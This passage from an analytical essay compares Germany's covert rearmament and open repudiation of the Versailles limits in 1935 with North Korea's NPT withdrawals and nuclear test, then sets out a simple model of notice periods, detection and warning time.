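Allied inspectors made almost 800 visits during a general inspection in the autumn of 1924, and the Allies' final report the following June listed thirteen kinds of violation. But Britain wanted to close the matter, and relations improved after the Locarno agreements of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. The naval inspectors had already left in 1924, and supervision of aviation ended under an agreement of May 1926, described in the Office of the Historian's *Air clauses*. The last control commission dissolved on 31 January 1927, before the two sides had settled a dispute over fortifications on the eastern border. Germany soon agreed to demolish 28 fortifications there and let individual Allied experts check the result. The League of Nations inherited a right to investigate but never used it.

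Foreign governments then relied on military attachés, spies and published material. British staff officers found evidence of the revived General Staff in the army ministry's telephone directory, which listed a section for it that the official army list omitted. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, catalogued eight types of violation, including secret training. By one estimate, about 7,000 more men than the treaty allowed received some military instruction in 1929. Milne did not consider the German army a threat to peace at that point, but he thought its leaders were preparing for a large expansion "at some future date, when the political situation may permit it".

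Burns and Urquidi, writing in 1968 from incomplete German records, conclude that intelligence worked about as well as inspection and that German cheating did not speed up after 1927. The first conclusion has good support, but the second needs some qualification. The army's stocks grew slowly, but the cabinet approved its first multi-year armament programme the year after the inspectors left. It may have had several reasons, but the absence of inspectors must at least have made the programme less risky.

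Burns and Urquidi also report other restraints on German rearmament. Many Germans supported disarmament, governments wanted to avoid disrupting their foreign policy, and after 1929 the army had to compete for money during the Depression. Most of these restraints weakened or disappeared once Hitler took power.

### From Geneva to conscription

Germany's first public step was to leave the negotiations. The Disarmament Conference had opened in Geneva in February 1932, and that December the main powers accepted that Germany should have equal rights within a system of security for all. In October 1933 Britain presented a revised plan under which the heavily armed states would begin reducing their weapons only after a four-year first stage, although international supervision would start earlier. On 14 October Hitler withdrew from the conference and the League of Nations. He could present the withdrawal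 as a protest against unequal treatment, and it also spared Germany inspections that might have exposed the secret rearmament already under way.

Withdrawal from the League did not release Germany from the Versailles limits. The League's Covenant required two years' notice, as the Washington Naval Treaty did, and also required a departing member to have fulfilled its international obligations. Germany therefore remained a member until October 1935 and repudiated the military clauses about seven months before the notice period ended. The other powers thus had a notice period, though for League membership rather than the arms limits, and Germany more than doubled its army during it.

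On 25 October 1933, Germany's defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ordered the armed forces to prepare for possible sanctions against Germany. His directive, quoted in *German preparation for aggression*, a collection of prosecution material from Nuremberg, gave secrecy priority over the preparations. In December, Hitler decided to triple the size of the army.

Burns and Urquidi give figures that trace its growth:

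| Date | Approximate size of the army |
|---|---|
| Versailles limit | 100,000 men |
| After the increase of October 1933 | 110,000 to 120,000 |
| End of summer 1934 | 170,000 |
| Under an order of October 1934 | 240,000 |
| Reached in mid-1935 | 300,000 |
| Goal that Hitler announced in March 1935 | 550,000 |

The disguises became less convincing as production increased. Krupp described tanks as tractors. *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that about 2,800 companies received direct arms contracts from the new government. On 9 March 1935 Hermann Göring, the aviation minister, revealed that Germany had an air force. On 16 March Hitler summoned the British, French, Italian and Polish ambassadors and gave them a law that restored conscription and provided for 36 divisions.

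### Why March 1935

At Nuremberg, the American prosecutor Sidney Alderman argued that Germany began to break openly with the treaty in March 1935 because it had gone as far as it could with hidden rearmament and training, and the next increase "could no longer be done under disguise and camouflage". The judges did not adopt this explanation in their own account of that month, though people often attribute it to the tribunal. They wrote that the government had decided to take its "first open steps" to free itself from the treaty.

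Alderman's argument is convincing for conscription, because a government cannot call up hundreds of thousands of men without telling them, and their families and employers would soon notice. It is less convincing in explaining why Hitler acted in that month, because much of the rearmament was already known. A French deputy, Georges Mandel, had described it in detail to parliament in November 1933. The French General Staff told the British attaché that Mandel was largely correct, though it disputed some of his numbers.

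Burns and Urquidi favour the explanation that Hitler was waiting for the return of the Saar, a coal-mining region that the League had governed since the war. Its inhabitants voted in January 1935 to return to Germany, and the transfer took place on 1 March. Until then Hitler had reason to fear that France would respond to an open breach by occupying the region. Raeder's notes support this, because they mention the Saar vote next to Hitler's demand for secrecy about submarines. Göring's announcement also gave 1 March as the date the air force had come into existence. The Saar explains why Hitler waited until March, but it explains less clearly why he acted so soon afterwards.

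Events in March 1935 gave Hitler an occasion to repudiate the limits openly. On 4 March the British government published a defence paper that justified higher military spending partly by German rearmament. On 15 March the French parliament approved longer service for conscripts, which gave Hitler a public excuse for his own conscription law the next day. Ian Kershaw's biography of Hitler (1998) describes a rushed decision. Hitler asked his military adjutant how large the new army should be, and he surprised many of his senior colleagues. The haste suggests that he had wanted to repudiate the limits for some time and chose the date opportunistically.

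Growing confidence was another reason for the announcement. Schuessler wrote that Hitler made it relying on the strengthening of the forces that had already taken place. After the Saar vote, Hitler also had an interest in exaggerating German power, which he could hardly do while denying that he was rearming. When British ministers visited Berlin later that month, he alarmed their government by falsely claiming that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air.

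These explanations are fairly compatible. Further growth needed a public law, the return of the Saar removed a reason to wait, and the French vote gave Hitler a pretext. If he had cared only about concealment, he could have kept the army at about 240,000 men and continued to store equipment.

### Condemnation, then a bargain

Britain protested on 18 March, and in the same note asked whether Hitler still wanted its foreign secretary to visit. The leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in northern Italy from 11 to 14 April. They agreed to oppose further unilateral repudiation of treaties where it endangered the peace of Europe, but announced no penalty for Germany's.

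The League Council met on 15 April at France's request. It condemned Germany for breaking the treaty unilaterally, with only Denmark abstaining, and set up a committee to consider economic measures against any state that did the same in future. Germany rejected the resolution on 20 April and denied that the Council's members had any right to judge it. In May France signed a mutual assistance treaty with the Soviet Union, which was the closest thing to a practical countermeasure that spring.

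Britain then legalised part of the breach in its own relations with Germany. The naval agreement of 18 June allowed Germany a fleet of 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage, and 45 percent in submarines, with an option to go higher. According to the Office of the Historian's *Naval clauses*, the agreement nullified the Versailles naval limits between Britain and Germany, though they technically remained in force for the other parties. Britain signed without the consent of France or Italy, two months after joining them in condemning unilateral action.

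Britain had a serious argument for the 1935 naval agreement. Germany was going to build warships anyway, nobody was prepared to stop it by force, and the existing naval limits would soon lapse because Japan had given notice of withdrawal. The agreement was meant to hold the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. But it also permitted what Germany had prepared in secret, and it showed France and Italy that Britain would make a separate deal.

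Germany did not keep to the new terms either. According to German naval records, the Scharnhorst-class battleships displaced 31,300 tons, but Germany had told Britain 26,000. Another battleship design displaced 41,700 tons, but Germany had reported 35,000. In April 1939 Hitler denounced the naval agreement.

### Whether the other powers lacked time

Germany was not ready for a major war in March 1935. Its army had not finished forming the 21 divisions planned in 1933, let alone the 36 that Hitler announced. The air force had perhaps 1,900 aircraft, many of them trainers or converted airliners, and most of the tanks were light vehicles armed only with machine guns. On 2 May Blomberg ordered commanders to plan, despite "the present inadequate state of our armaments", for a surprise operation, apparently the occupation of the demilitarised Rhineland on Germany's western border.

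France could still have fought Germany with a large advantage, so the powers that had signed Versailles had time to coerce Germany when Hitler made his announcement and for at least a year afterwards. They had less time to match German production. By late 1933 the French General Staff believed that German aircraft factories were preparing for mass production, which neither French nor British industry could then manage. New factories take years to build, so Germany's secret industrial work shortened the warning for governments that chose to respond by rearming.

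They had also known enough to act much earlier. In October 1933 General Gamelin of the French army told the British attaché that Germany had about 140,000 men under arms, including some short-service men, and was working towards twenty-one divisions. Burns and Urquidi judge the troop figure quite accurate in light of later evidence, though they think the French probably overestimated German artillery. France had already sent London a dossier on German violations in August for comment. The War Office agreed with about 90 percent of the evidence, but the Foreign Office did not answer for months.

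The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, explained in November that an examination might disrupt the disarmament talks. In December his reason was that Britain's evidence came largely from secret sources and would not stand up as public proof. When France prepared to take its case to the League anyway, the Foreign Office told its ambassador in January 1934 to warn of "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France dropped the matter.

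Simon's point about proof was a real difficulty, since Germany had admitted no inspectors since 1927 and governments had no recent inspection findings to cite. But better proof would probably not have changed British policy, because many British officials thought the Versailles limits unfair and hoped to replace them with a new agreement that accepted some German rearmament. In the spring of 1934 the Foreign Office admitted internally that it had been inclined to take the violations for granted.

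French leaders also hesitated because they overestimated German strength. French estimates often counted members of Nazi organisations as trained soldiers, and in February 1934 Marshal Pétain put German strength at 840,000 men. Governments that knew about the secret preparations could thus be deterred by their own exaggerated estimates of the results. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, French leaders still underestimated their own superiority and did not send their army to expel them.

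## North Korea from 1992 to 2006: two withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike Germany under the Versailles limits, North Korea had a lawful way to leave its treaty, through Article X of the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993 and again in January 2003, both times soon after others had found signs of undeclared nuclear work, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006. No state had left the treaty before, so this case is the best available evidence of how the three-month notice period works against a government that has been cheating.

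### A plutonium declaration that did not add up

North Korea grudgingly joined the NPT in December 1985 because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear assistance (du Preez and Potter, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, 2003). Members have eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea's did not enter into force until April 1992. By then the country had a small reactor and a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear research centre. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from the leftover uranium and radioactive waste.

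In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel at the plant only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. A bomb needs several kilograms. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste to check this account. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in spent fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should have the same mixture. Separated plutonium also slowly produces americium, an element that reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium indicates when the plutonium was separated.

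The sample results contradicted North Korea's declaration. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, explained them in a briefing to the Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA 1993). The waste came from plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium had produced waste that North Korea had not shown. Blix compared the waste and the plutonium to "two gloves which don't match". The samples also suggested that North Korea had carried out several rounds of reprocessing, though it admitted only one. The IAEA could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

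Inspectors looked for the missing waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite photographs that the United States gave the agency showed two likely storage sites at Yongbyon. At the first, workers had concealed the lower floor of a building by landscaping the ground around it, so inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. At the second, workers had covered the site with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

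On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which allows the agency to visit places beyond those a state has declared. The agency had never before requested one at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a hostile country. American photographs had led inspectors to these sites, but the inspectors' own samples had already given them reason to look.

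### The first notice, March to June 1993

The IAEA's Board of Governors declared inspection of the two suspect sites essential on 25 February and gave Blix a month to report. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the three-month notice period ended. Four days later the minister of atomic energy answered that his country "cannot receive the Agency inspection teams", according to the correspondence in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency therefore kept its legal right to inspect during the notice period but could not use it at the two sites. North Korea did let inspectors in that May to change the tapes and batteries in the agency's cameras at declared facilities.

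The Board found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with safeguards, but did not threaten a penalty. China and Pakistan abstained. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that the four permanent members other than China and most of the elected members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but that Chinese opposition weakened the text.

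Direct talks with the United States achieved more. In a joint statement on 11 June 1993, the day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The notice period worked partly as its drafters had hoped, because it gave both governments a deadline for reaching a deal. But North Korea had not revoked its notice, and the agency still could not inspect the waste sites.

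### The Agreed Framework

The dispute over the old plutonium became much harder to resolve in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded more than 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor. The IAEA had wanted to select and measure some of the rods, which could have revealed whether operators had already replaced some of the fuel and reprocessed it. The operators removed the rods in a way that destroyed this evidence. In June the agency suspended most of its technical aid to North Korea, and North Korea resigned from the IAEA, though the resignation did not end its NPT membership. The United States sought sanctions and prepared plans to bomb Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, and negotiations resumed.

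North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel factory and two larger reactors under construction, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange the construction of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until much of the reactor project was complete, so the two governments had postponed the question of the missing plutonium for years.

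The freeze nevertheless prevented a lot of plutonium production. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports a Congressional Research Service estimate that the small reactor could produce enough plutonium for one bomb a year. At that rate, the eight-year freeze kept North Korea from making perhaps eight bombs' worth with that reactor alone, and the unfinished reactors would have produced much more. But inspectors were watching only the plutonium facilities they knew about.

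### Enrichment and the October 2002 confrontation

North Korea could also make a bomb from enriched uranium, without using the reactor or the sealed fuel. A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor because it gives off little heat. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote in his memoirs that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's own enrichment work, sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. Two dozen are enough to study and copy, but enriching enough uranium for a bomb a year would take roughly a thousand of the better model. North Korea also tried to buy large quantities of aluminium tubing suitable for centrifuges.

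The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. But in 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that analysts had only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme existed, though they were more confident about the purchases.

James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang in early October 2002. The Americans said afterwards that the officials had admitted to an enrichment programme. In a November broadcast that Kerr cites, North Korea called this account a "fabrication" and claimed to have said only that it was entitled to nuclear weapons if the United States violated their agreement. Neither government published a transcript. The conflicting accounts could have come from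 a misunderstanding, if a North Korean official defended his country's right to such weapons and the Americans took this as a confession.

Later events support the American claim that some programme existed. North Korea announced success in experimental enrichment in 2009. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a hall at Yongbyon that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges. These events do not establish how far the work had advanced in 2002 or what the officials told Kelly.

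### The end of the freeze

On 14 November 2002, the American-led consortium running the reactor project suspended the oil deliveries. North Korea told the IAEA on 12 December that it was ending the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The agency proposed talks on replacing the freeze with ordinary safeguards, which would have kept many of the same instruments in place. North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States.

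The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what followed almost day by day. Between 21 and 24 December, North Korean staff cut seals and disabled cameras at the reactor, the spent fuel pond, the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant. On 27 December the government ordered the inspectors out, and the last two left on 31 December. The agency knew immediately that the material was no longer under safeguards, but it could not prevent its use.

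The Board demanded on 6 January 2003 that North Korea restore the seals and explain the enrichment reports. On 10 January North Korea declared it was leaving the NPT. A former Clinton adviser who had helped draft the Agreed Framework told RFE/RL that North Korea left in reaction to the Board's demands, which could have exposed a weapons programme. The timing fits that explanation, as it did in 1993. But the inspectors had already gone by January, so leaving the treaty mainly removed a legal obligation that North Korea had stopped honouring.

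### North Korea's stated reasons

In its 1993 notice, North Korea gave two main reasons for withdrawing, which the IAEA report reproduces. The United States and South Korea had resumed a large military exercise called Team Spirit, which the North considered a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the IAEA was demanding access to military sites on the basis of American intelligence. North Korea also complained that nobody was inspecting American bases in South Korea, where it claimed nuclear weapons remained. But the United States had announced in 1991 that it would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons worldwide, and South Korea had declared itself free of nuclear weapons that December.

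The North Korean state news agency gave a much longer account in January 2003 (KCNA, 2003), and many of its complaints about the Agreed Framework were accurate. The supply contract for the reactors came nearly eight months late, and the first ceremony on the site was not until August 1997. By 2003, when the first reactor should have been ready, builders had barely started on it. KCNA also complained that oil had arrived irregularly and that the United States had waited until 1999 to ease some trade sanctions.

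The military complaints also had some basis. President George W. Bush had included North Korea in an "axis of evil", and a leaked American review listed it among the countries the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons against. The Agreed Framework had required the United States to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* therefore counts the review as an American violation.

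These grievances could explain why North Korea wanted a deterrent, but they do not excuse the secret work, some of which predated them. The undeclared plutonium dated from before the Agreed Framework, and Khan's dealings with North Korea began well before Bush took office. Ford adds that North Korea could already deter an invasion by threatening Seoul with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. North Korea's leaders may still have feared an attack. Article X lets a government judge its own supreme interests, so resolving this factual disagreement could not settle whether the exit was lawful.

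### Did one more day suffice?

On 10 January, the government declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. It was resuming the notice period from where it had stopped in June 1993, with one day remaining. Its UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, said the withdrawal would take effect on 11 January.

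There is a reasonable argument for this method of counting. In 1993 North Korea had properly given notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the Security Council, who then had almost ten years to consider it. Article X does not forbid a state from pausing its notice, and the United States had agreed to a joint statement recording the pause. KCNA argued that North Korea had held a "unique status" since then, and quoted an American official and Blix recognising this in 1993 and 1994. However, neither man agreed, even in KCNA's quotations, that one day's notice would be enough to complete the withdrawal.

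The arguments against it are stronger. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but does not mention storing one for later use. On that reading, North Korea either revoked its notice in 1993 or left the treaty then, and under the Agreed Framework it promised to remain a party. One day's notice also left the other parties no time to respond to the situation in 2003, which included an alleged enrichment programme and the removal of seals from spent fuel. If notices could be stored, any state could announce its withdrawal once, settle the resulting crisis, and then leave overnight at any later time.

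North Korea's explanations in 2003 weakened its position further. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, it apparently felt no need to give new reasons because it was only ending the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal. But du Preez and Potter report that its letter to the other parties cited the "axis of evil" speech and the American policy of pre-emptive attack, neither of which existed in 1993. If those were the extraordinary events that justified withdrawal, the three-month notice period should have started in 2003.

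North Korea may still have left the treaty despite giving short notice. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, reads the three months' notice as a promise by members that may not be a condition for a valid exit. A state that broke the promise might then be out at once but owe compensation to anyone harmed by the short notice. This conflicts with the rule Helfer describes, that an exit has no legal effect unless it meets the treaty's terms. Most observers took a middle position and treated the January statement as a new notice, which expired on 10 April 2003. NYCLA, a New York lawyers' association, supports that result because no party used the Vienna Convention's procedure for objecting. Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia* still describes the exit as legally questionable.

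The parties have never decided between these views. The treaty has no court or committee with the power to rule on a member's status, and its conferences work by consensus. Either decision would also have been awkward, because accepting the exit would confirm that a state can break the treaty and then leave it, while rejecting it would leave the parties with a nuclear-armed member in open violation of Article II, which bans acquiring nuclear weapons. Hiroshima for Peace's *Chapter 2 Nuclear Non-Proliferation* notes that even if the exit was valid, North Korea would have violated Article II if it had acquired a weapon before leaving.

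Ford describes how conference chairs avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty by keeping its nameplate out of sight without discarding it. The question was still open in May 2026, when North Korea's UN envoy rejected American criticism at an NPT review conference and repeated that his country was not bound by the treaty, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

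### Which material supplied the first weapons

The arguments of 2002 and 2003 were mainly about North Korea's secret stock of enriched uranium and its declared stock of spent fuel. North Korea may also have kept some of the plutonium it had separated before inspectors arrived in 1992.

| Material | Known to inspectors? | Estimated quantity at the time of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated before 1992 | Mostly undeclared | Enough for one or two weapons, by American estimates |
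| Spent fuel unloaded in 1994 | Declared, and under seal until December 2002 | More than 8,000 rods containing 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for about five weapons |
| Enriched uranium | Undeclared | No confirmed stock of weapons-grade material |

The enrichment programme probably contributed nothing to the first weapons. Even the CIA did not expect the suspected plant to operate fully until about the middle of the decade. After the 2006 test the United States detected radioactive debris, and American officials told reporters that the device had used plutonium.

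It is harder to say which plutonium North Korea used. American officials disagreed about the early stock. A State Department official told Kerr that intelligence agencies believed North Korea had already made one or two weapons, while the CIA publicly claimed only that it had produced enough plutonium for them. If North Korea had already made weapons, it had completed a sneakout years before it left the treaty. Nobody has published proof of this, and the estimate depends on how much fuel North Korea had removed from the reactor before 1992, which inspectors could no longer determine after North Korea unloaded the reactor in 1994.

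The sealed fuel held at least twice as much plutonium as the early stock probably did. North Korea also restarted its reactor in early 2003 and unloaded another batch of fuel in 2005. Secretly separated plutonium therefore probably made up less than a third of what was available by the time of the test. It could have supplied the first device, but most of the plutonium in the first arsenal must have come from fuel that inspectors had counted and watched for eight years.

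North Korea's exit was therefore closer to a breakout with declared assets than its reputation for secret cheating suggests. Covert preparation still helped, because engineers had practised reprocessing before inspectors arrived. South Korea's intelligence service also told legislators in 2003 that the North had carried out about 70 high-explosive tests of the kind used in developing a nuclear weapon. Such tests can shorten the time between obtaining plutonium and having a bomb, and inspectors who only account for nuclear material are unlikely to find them. The enrichment programme, the best-known part of the covert work, led to the confrontation that ended the freeze but supplied little or none of the material in the first bombs.

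### From exit to test

The dates below come from North Korea's own claims, apart from the exit and the test.

| Date | Event | Time since the exit announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its exit | – |
| Late April 2003 | Its officials tell American diplomats in Beijing that it has nuclear weapons | 3½ months |
| 30 June 2003 | It finishes reprocessing the spent fuel, as it told the United States in July | Under 6 months |
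| 10 February 2005 | It claims publicly to have manufactured nuclear weapons | 25 months |
| 9 October 2006 | It conducts its first nuclear test | 3 years 9 months |

North Korea had an interest in exaggerating its progress, because convincing a rival that it had a bomb could deter an attack before the bomb existed. Its claim to have reprocessed its spent fuel has the best support. In January 2004, North Korean officials showed Hecker the fuel pond, and the rods were gone. They also handed him a jar of what they said was 200 grams of plutonium metal. He thought it could well be plutonium, but could not verify when they had made it.

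The test proves only that North Korea had a nuclear explosive by October 2006. It may have built one much earlier, since a state can own a bomb without testing it, as South Africa did in the 1980s. The test does not show that North Korea had a reliable weapon that a missile could carry by that date. The explosion was smaller than one kiloton, less than a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield and well below the four kilotons that North Korea had reportedly told China to expect, so the design may still have needed work.

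North Korean officials told Hecker that reprocessing had begun in mid-January 2003, within days of the withdrawal. If North Korea had given a full three months' notice and left the fuel alone during that time, it would have finished reprocessing about three months later, around late September instead of June. Continued inspections could have delayed the plutonium longer, but North Korea had ended them before it withdrew.

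### Why the Security Council did not act on the exit

The Security Council received North Korea's withdrawal letter on 10 January 2003. *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (UN News, 2003) reported that the Council's president that month, the French ambassador, said members would consult on the letter the following week. On 12 February the IAEA's Board voted 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to report North Korea for further violations. The Board did not accept that North Korea was already free of its safeguards obligations. *The crisis in North Korea* (Carlson, 2003) ties the Board's decision to the rule that a withdrawing state stays bound by safeguards during its notice period.

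The UN Security Council discussed North Korea's withdrawal on 9 April 2003, one day before it took effect by the common interpretation. Members met behind closed doors, and the Council's president told reporters that they had expressed concern and would follow developments. The Council adopted no resolution or formal statement, and it did not ask North Korea to keep observing the treaty while members examined its reasons for leaving.

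China was the main obstacle to action by the Council. It had blocked a critical statement the day before, arguing that the statement would complicate diplomacy, and Russia also opposed the Council's involvement. Ford says China kept the Council from acting on the withdrawal until the first nuclear test, and he thinks China and Russia tolerate proliferation when it mostly threatens the United States and its allies. But China was pursuing a diplomatic alternative. It hosted talks with North Korea and the United States two weeks later, and from August it hosted the six-party talks, which also included South Korea, Japan and Russia.

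Chinese obstruction was only part of the explanation. Du Preez and Potter report that the United States helped put North Korea on the agenda before the deadline but did not press for action. American forces had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier, and the war had deeply divided the Council. In January, the White House spokesman had played down the withdrawal, calling it secondary to North Korea's earlier admission of cheating. South Korea's outgoing president and president-elect both opposed isolating the North.

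The danger of war probably made all these governments more cautious. On the day of the exit, Pak warned that his country would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, according to the United Nations' summary, *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). The threat was credible even if North Korea had no usable nuclear weapon, because its artillery could reach Seoul. A longer notice period would not have removed that danger or changed Chinese policy.

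The Council moved much faster in 2006. In July it condemned a series of North Korean missile launches and demanded an end to the missile programme. On 14 October, five days after the nuclear test, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made its sanctions binding. The resolution banned trade in heavy weapons, luxury goods and items useful to the nuclear and missile programmes, and it demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal from the NPT. Governments could support that wording whether or not they thought the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's Board had little to add, since it had already referred the case and had no inspectors in the country.

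By then North Korea had separated its plutonium and exploded a device, so sanctions could only punish it or make it harder to build more devices. Negotiators won another freeze at Yongbyon, and inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea asked them to leave in 2009 and tested a second device that May.

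## When a state stops hiding, and how much warning is left

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after the country had tested a bomb, and France did not move against Germany in 1935, although it could still have fought with a large advantage. Whether a response comes in time depends on when the other parties learn of the preparations, how much work remains, and how fast they can act. The simple model below separates these quantities, using invented figures that are not estimates for any real weapon.

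### A timing model

Let N be the notice period, T the time the state still needs to complete the capability when it announces its withdrawal, and R the time the other parties need to respond, all in months. The warning is the time from when the other parties learn of the danger to when the capability is complete. A response can succeed only if the warning is at least R. The table uses N = 12 and R = 9, with T = 6 except where the capability is already complete.

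| What the leaving state does | Warning | In the example | Enough for R = 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the limit until the notice expires, then finishes the work | N + T | 18 months | Yes |
| Keeps working during the notice period | T | 6 months | No |
| Announces with the capability already complete | 0 | 0 months | No |
| Keeps working, but inspectors find the work D months before the announcement | D + T | 10 months, if D = 4 | Yes |

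Early detection gives other governments more warning whatever the state does afterwards, while the notice period does so only if the state obeys it. But governments can waste the extra time, as Britain and France did after learning of German rearmament well over a year before Hitler announced it.

R also depends on the kind of response. A government can protest within a day and might organise an air strike in weeks, but may need years to build matching forces. The other parties do not know T either. If they think the leaving state has years of work left, they may wait too long, and if they think it has already finished, they may give up while they could still stop it.

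### How long to hide

Hiding for longer shortens T but gives others more time to discover the project. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of discovering it each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The chance that the project stays hidden for m months is then 0.95^m, which is 0.54 for 12 months and 0.29 for 24. A weapon that takes 36 months has a 0.16 chance of being finished in secret.

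However, the state only has to hide until it can finish the remaining work before its rivals can respond. If they need nine months, it must hide for the first 27 of the 36 months, and it has a 0.25 chance of doing so. If they need only three months, it must hide for 33, and its chance falls to 0.18. If they need eighteen, it must hide for eighteen, and its chance rises to 0.40. A faster response therefore also makes detection more likely, because the state has to stay hidden for longer.

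Secrecy also slows the work down. IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) quotes the political scientist Vipin Narang, who says that hiding a weapons programme makes it less efficient and gives others time to detect it. If work in the open goes one and a half times as fast, the state could emerge after 22.5 months, because the remaining 13.5 months of secret work would take only nine in the open. Its chance of reaching that point undetected would rise to 0.32. The state therefore has a reason to go public before the weapon is finished, even if nobody has discovered anything.

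The constant 5 percent risk of discovery is the least realistic assumption, because the risk usually varies with the stage of the work. Digging a tunnel or testing a missile is easier to see than running a finished plant. A state that has left its most visible step until last therefore has a strong reason to announce its withdrawal just before taking it. Some discoveries are close to random, however. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

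### Reasons to go public

The simplest reason for a state to stop hiding a project is that it has been exposed. Once rivals know about the project, secrecy protects less of it, while membership of the treaty still gives inspectors a legal claim to visit. North Korea twice announced its withdrawal, each time soon after discoveries or accusations. In other cases the next stage is too large to hide, as conscription was for Germany.

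A state may also want to bargain. In a paper on non-proliferation deals, Bas and Coe conclude that governments are most likely to reach one when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or when they believe it is close to success, but not in between. The late deal has to be more generous to the state with the programme. If that state expects such an offer, it will refuse an early deal and keep working. The prospect of a better deal also gives it a reason to reveal its progress, or exaggerate it, once T is short.

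States can bargain this way without building a weapon. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how a Yugoslav general, Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. The paper lists Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among the other countries that have used their potential to build a bomb for deterrence or political leverage.

Finally, the state may want to deter its rivals. In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, a state that succeeds in arming gets better terms from its rival because the success immediately becomes common knowledge. A state that kept its new weapon secret would not get these terms, though it could still use the weapon in a surprise attack. A leak or an ambiguous statement may be enough to deter rivals while the state stays in the treaty, but open withdrawal makes its claim to have the weapon easier to believe.

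### Who can afford to work in the open

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes four ways states have pursued nuclear weapons. Hedging means keeping the option of a bomb without deciding to build one. Sprinting means building openly and as fast as possible. Sheltered pursuit means relying on a great power for protection from attack or pressure while working on a bomb. Hiding means building in secret. According to a review from NDU Press (2024), Narang's later book predicts a state's choice using a series of yes-or-no questions about the threats it faces, its alliances, domestic agreement on wanting a bomb, its vulnerability to intervention, and protection by a superpower.

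A state that prepares covertly and then exits combines two of these strategies, hiding first and then sprinting. Narang's theory suggests why it would switch. Sprinting suits states that outsiders cannot easily stop, and a vulnerable state comes closer to that position when the time it needs to finish falls below its rivals' response time, R. The theory also offers another reading of North Korea, which *Seeking the Bomb* classes as a case of sheltered pursuit. Chinese opposition to pressure probably lengthened R, so North Korea could leave the treaty with more work unfinished than an isolated state could have risked.

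### What rivals do while they watch

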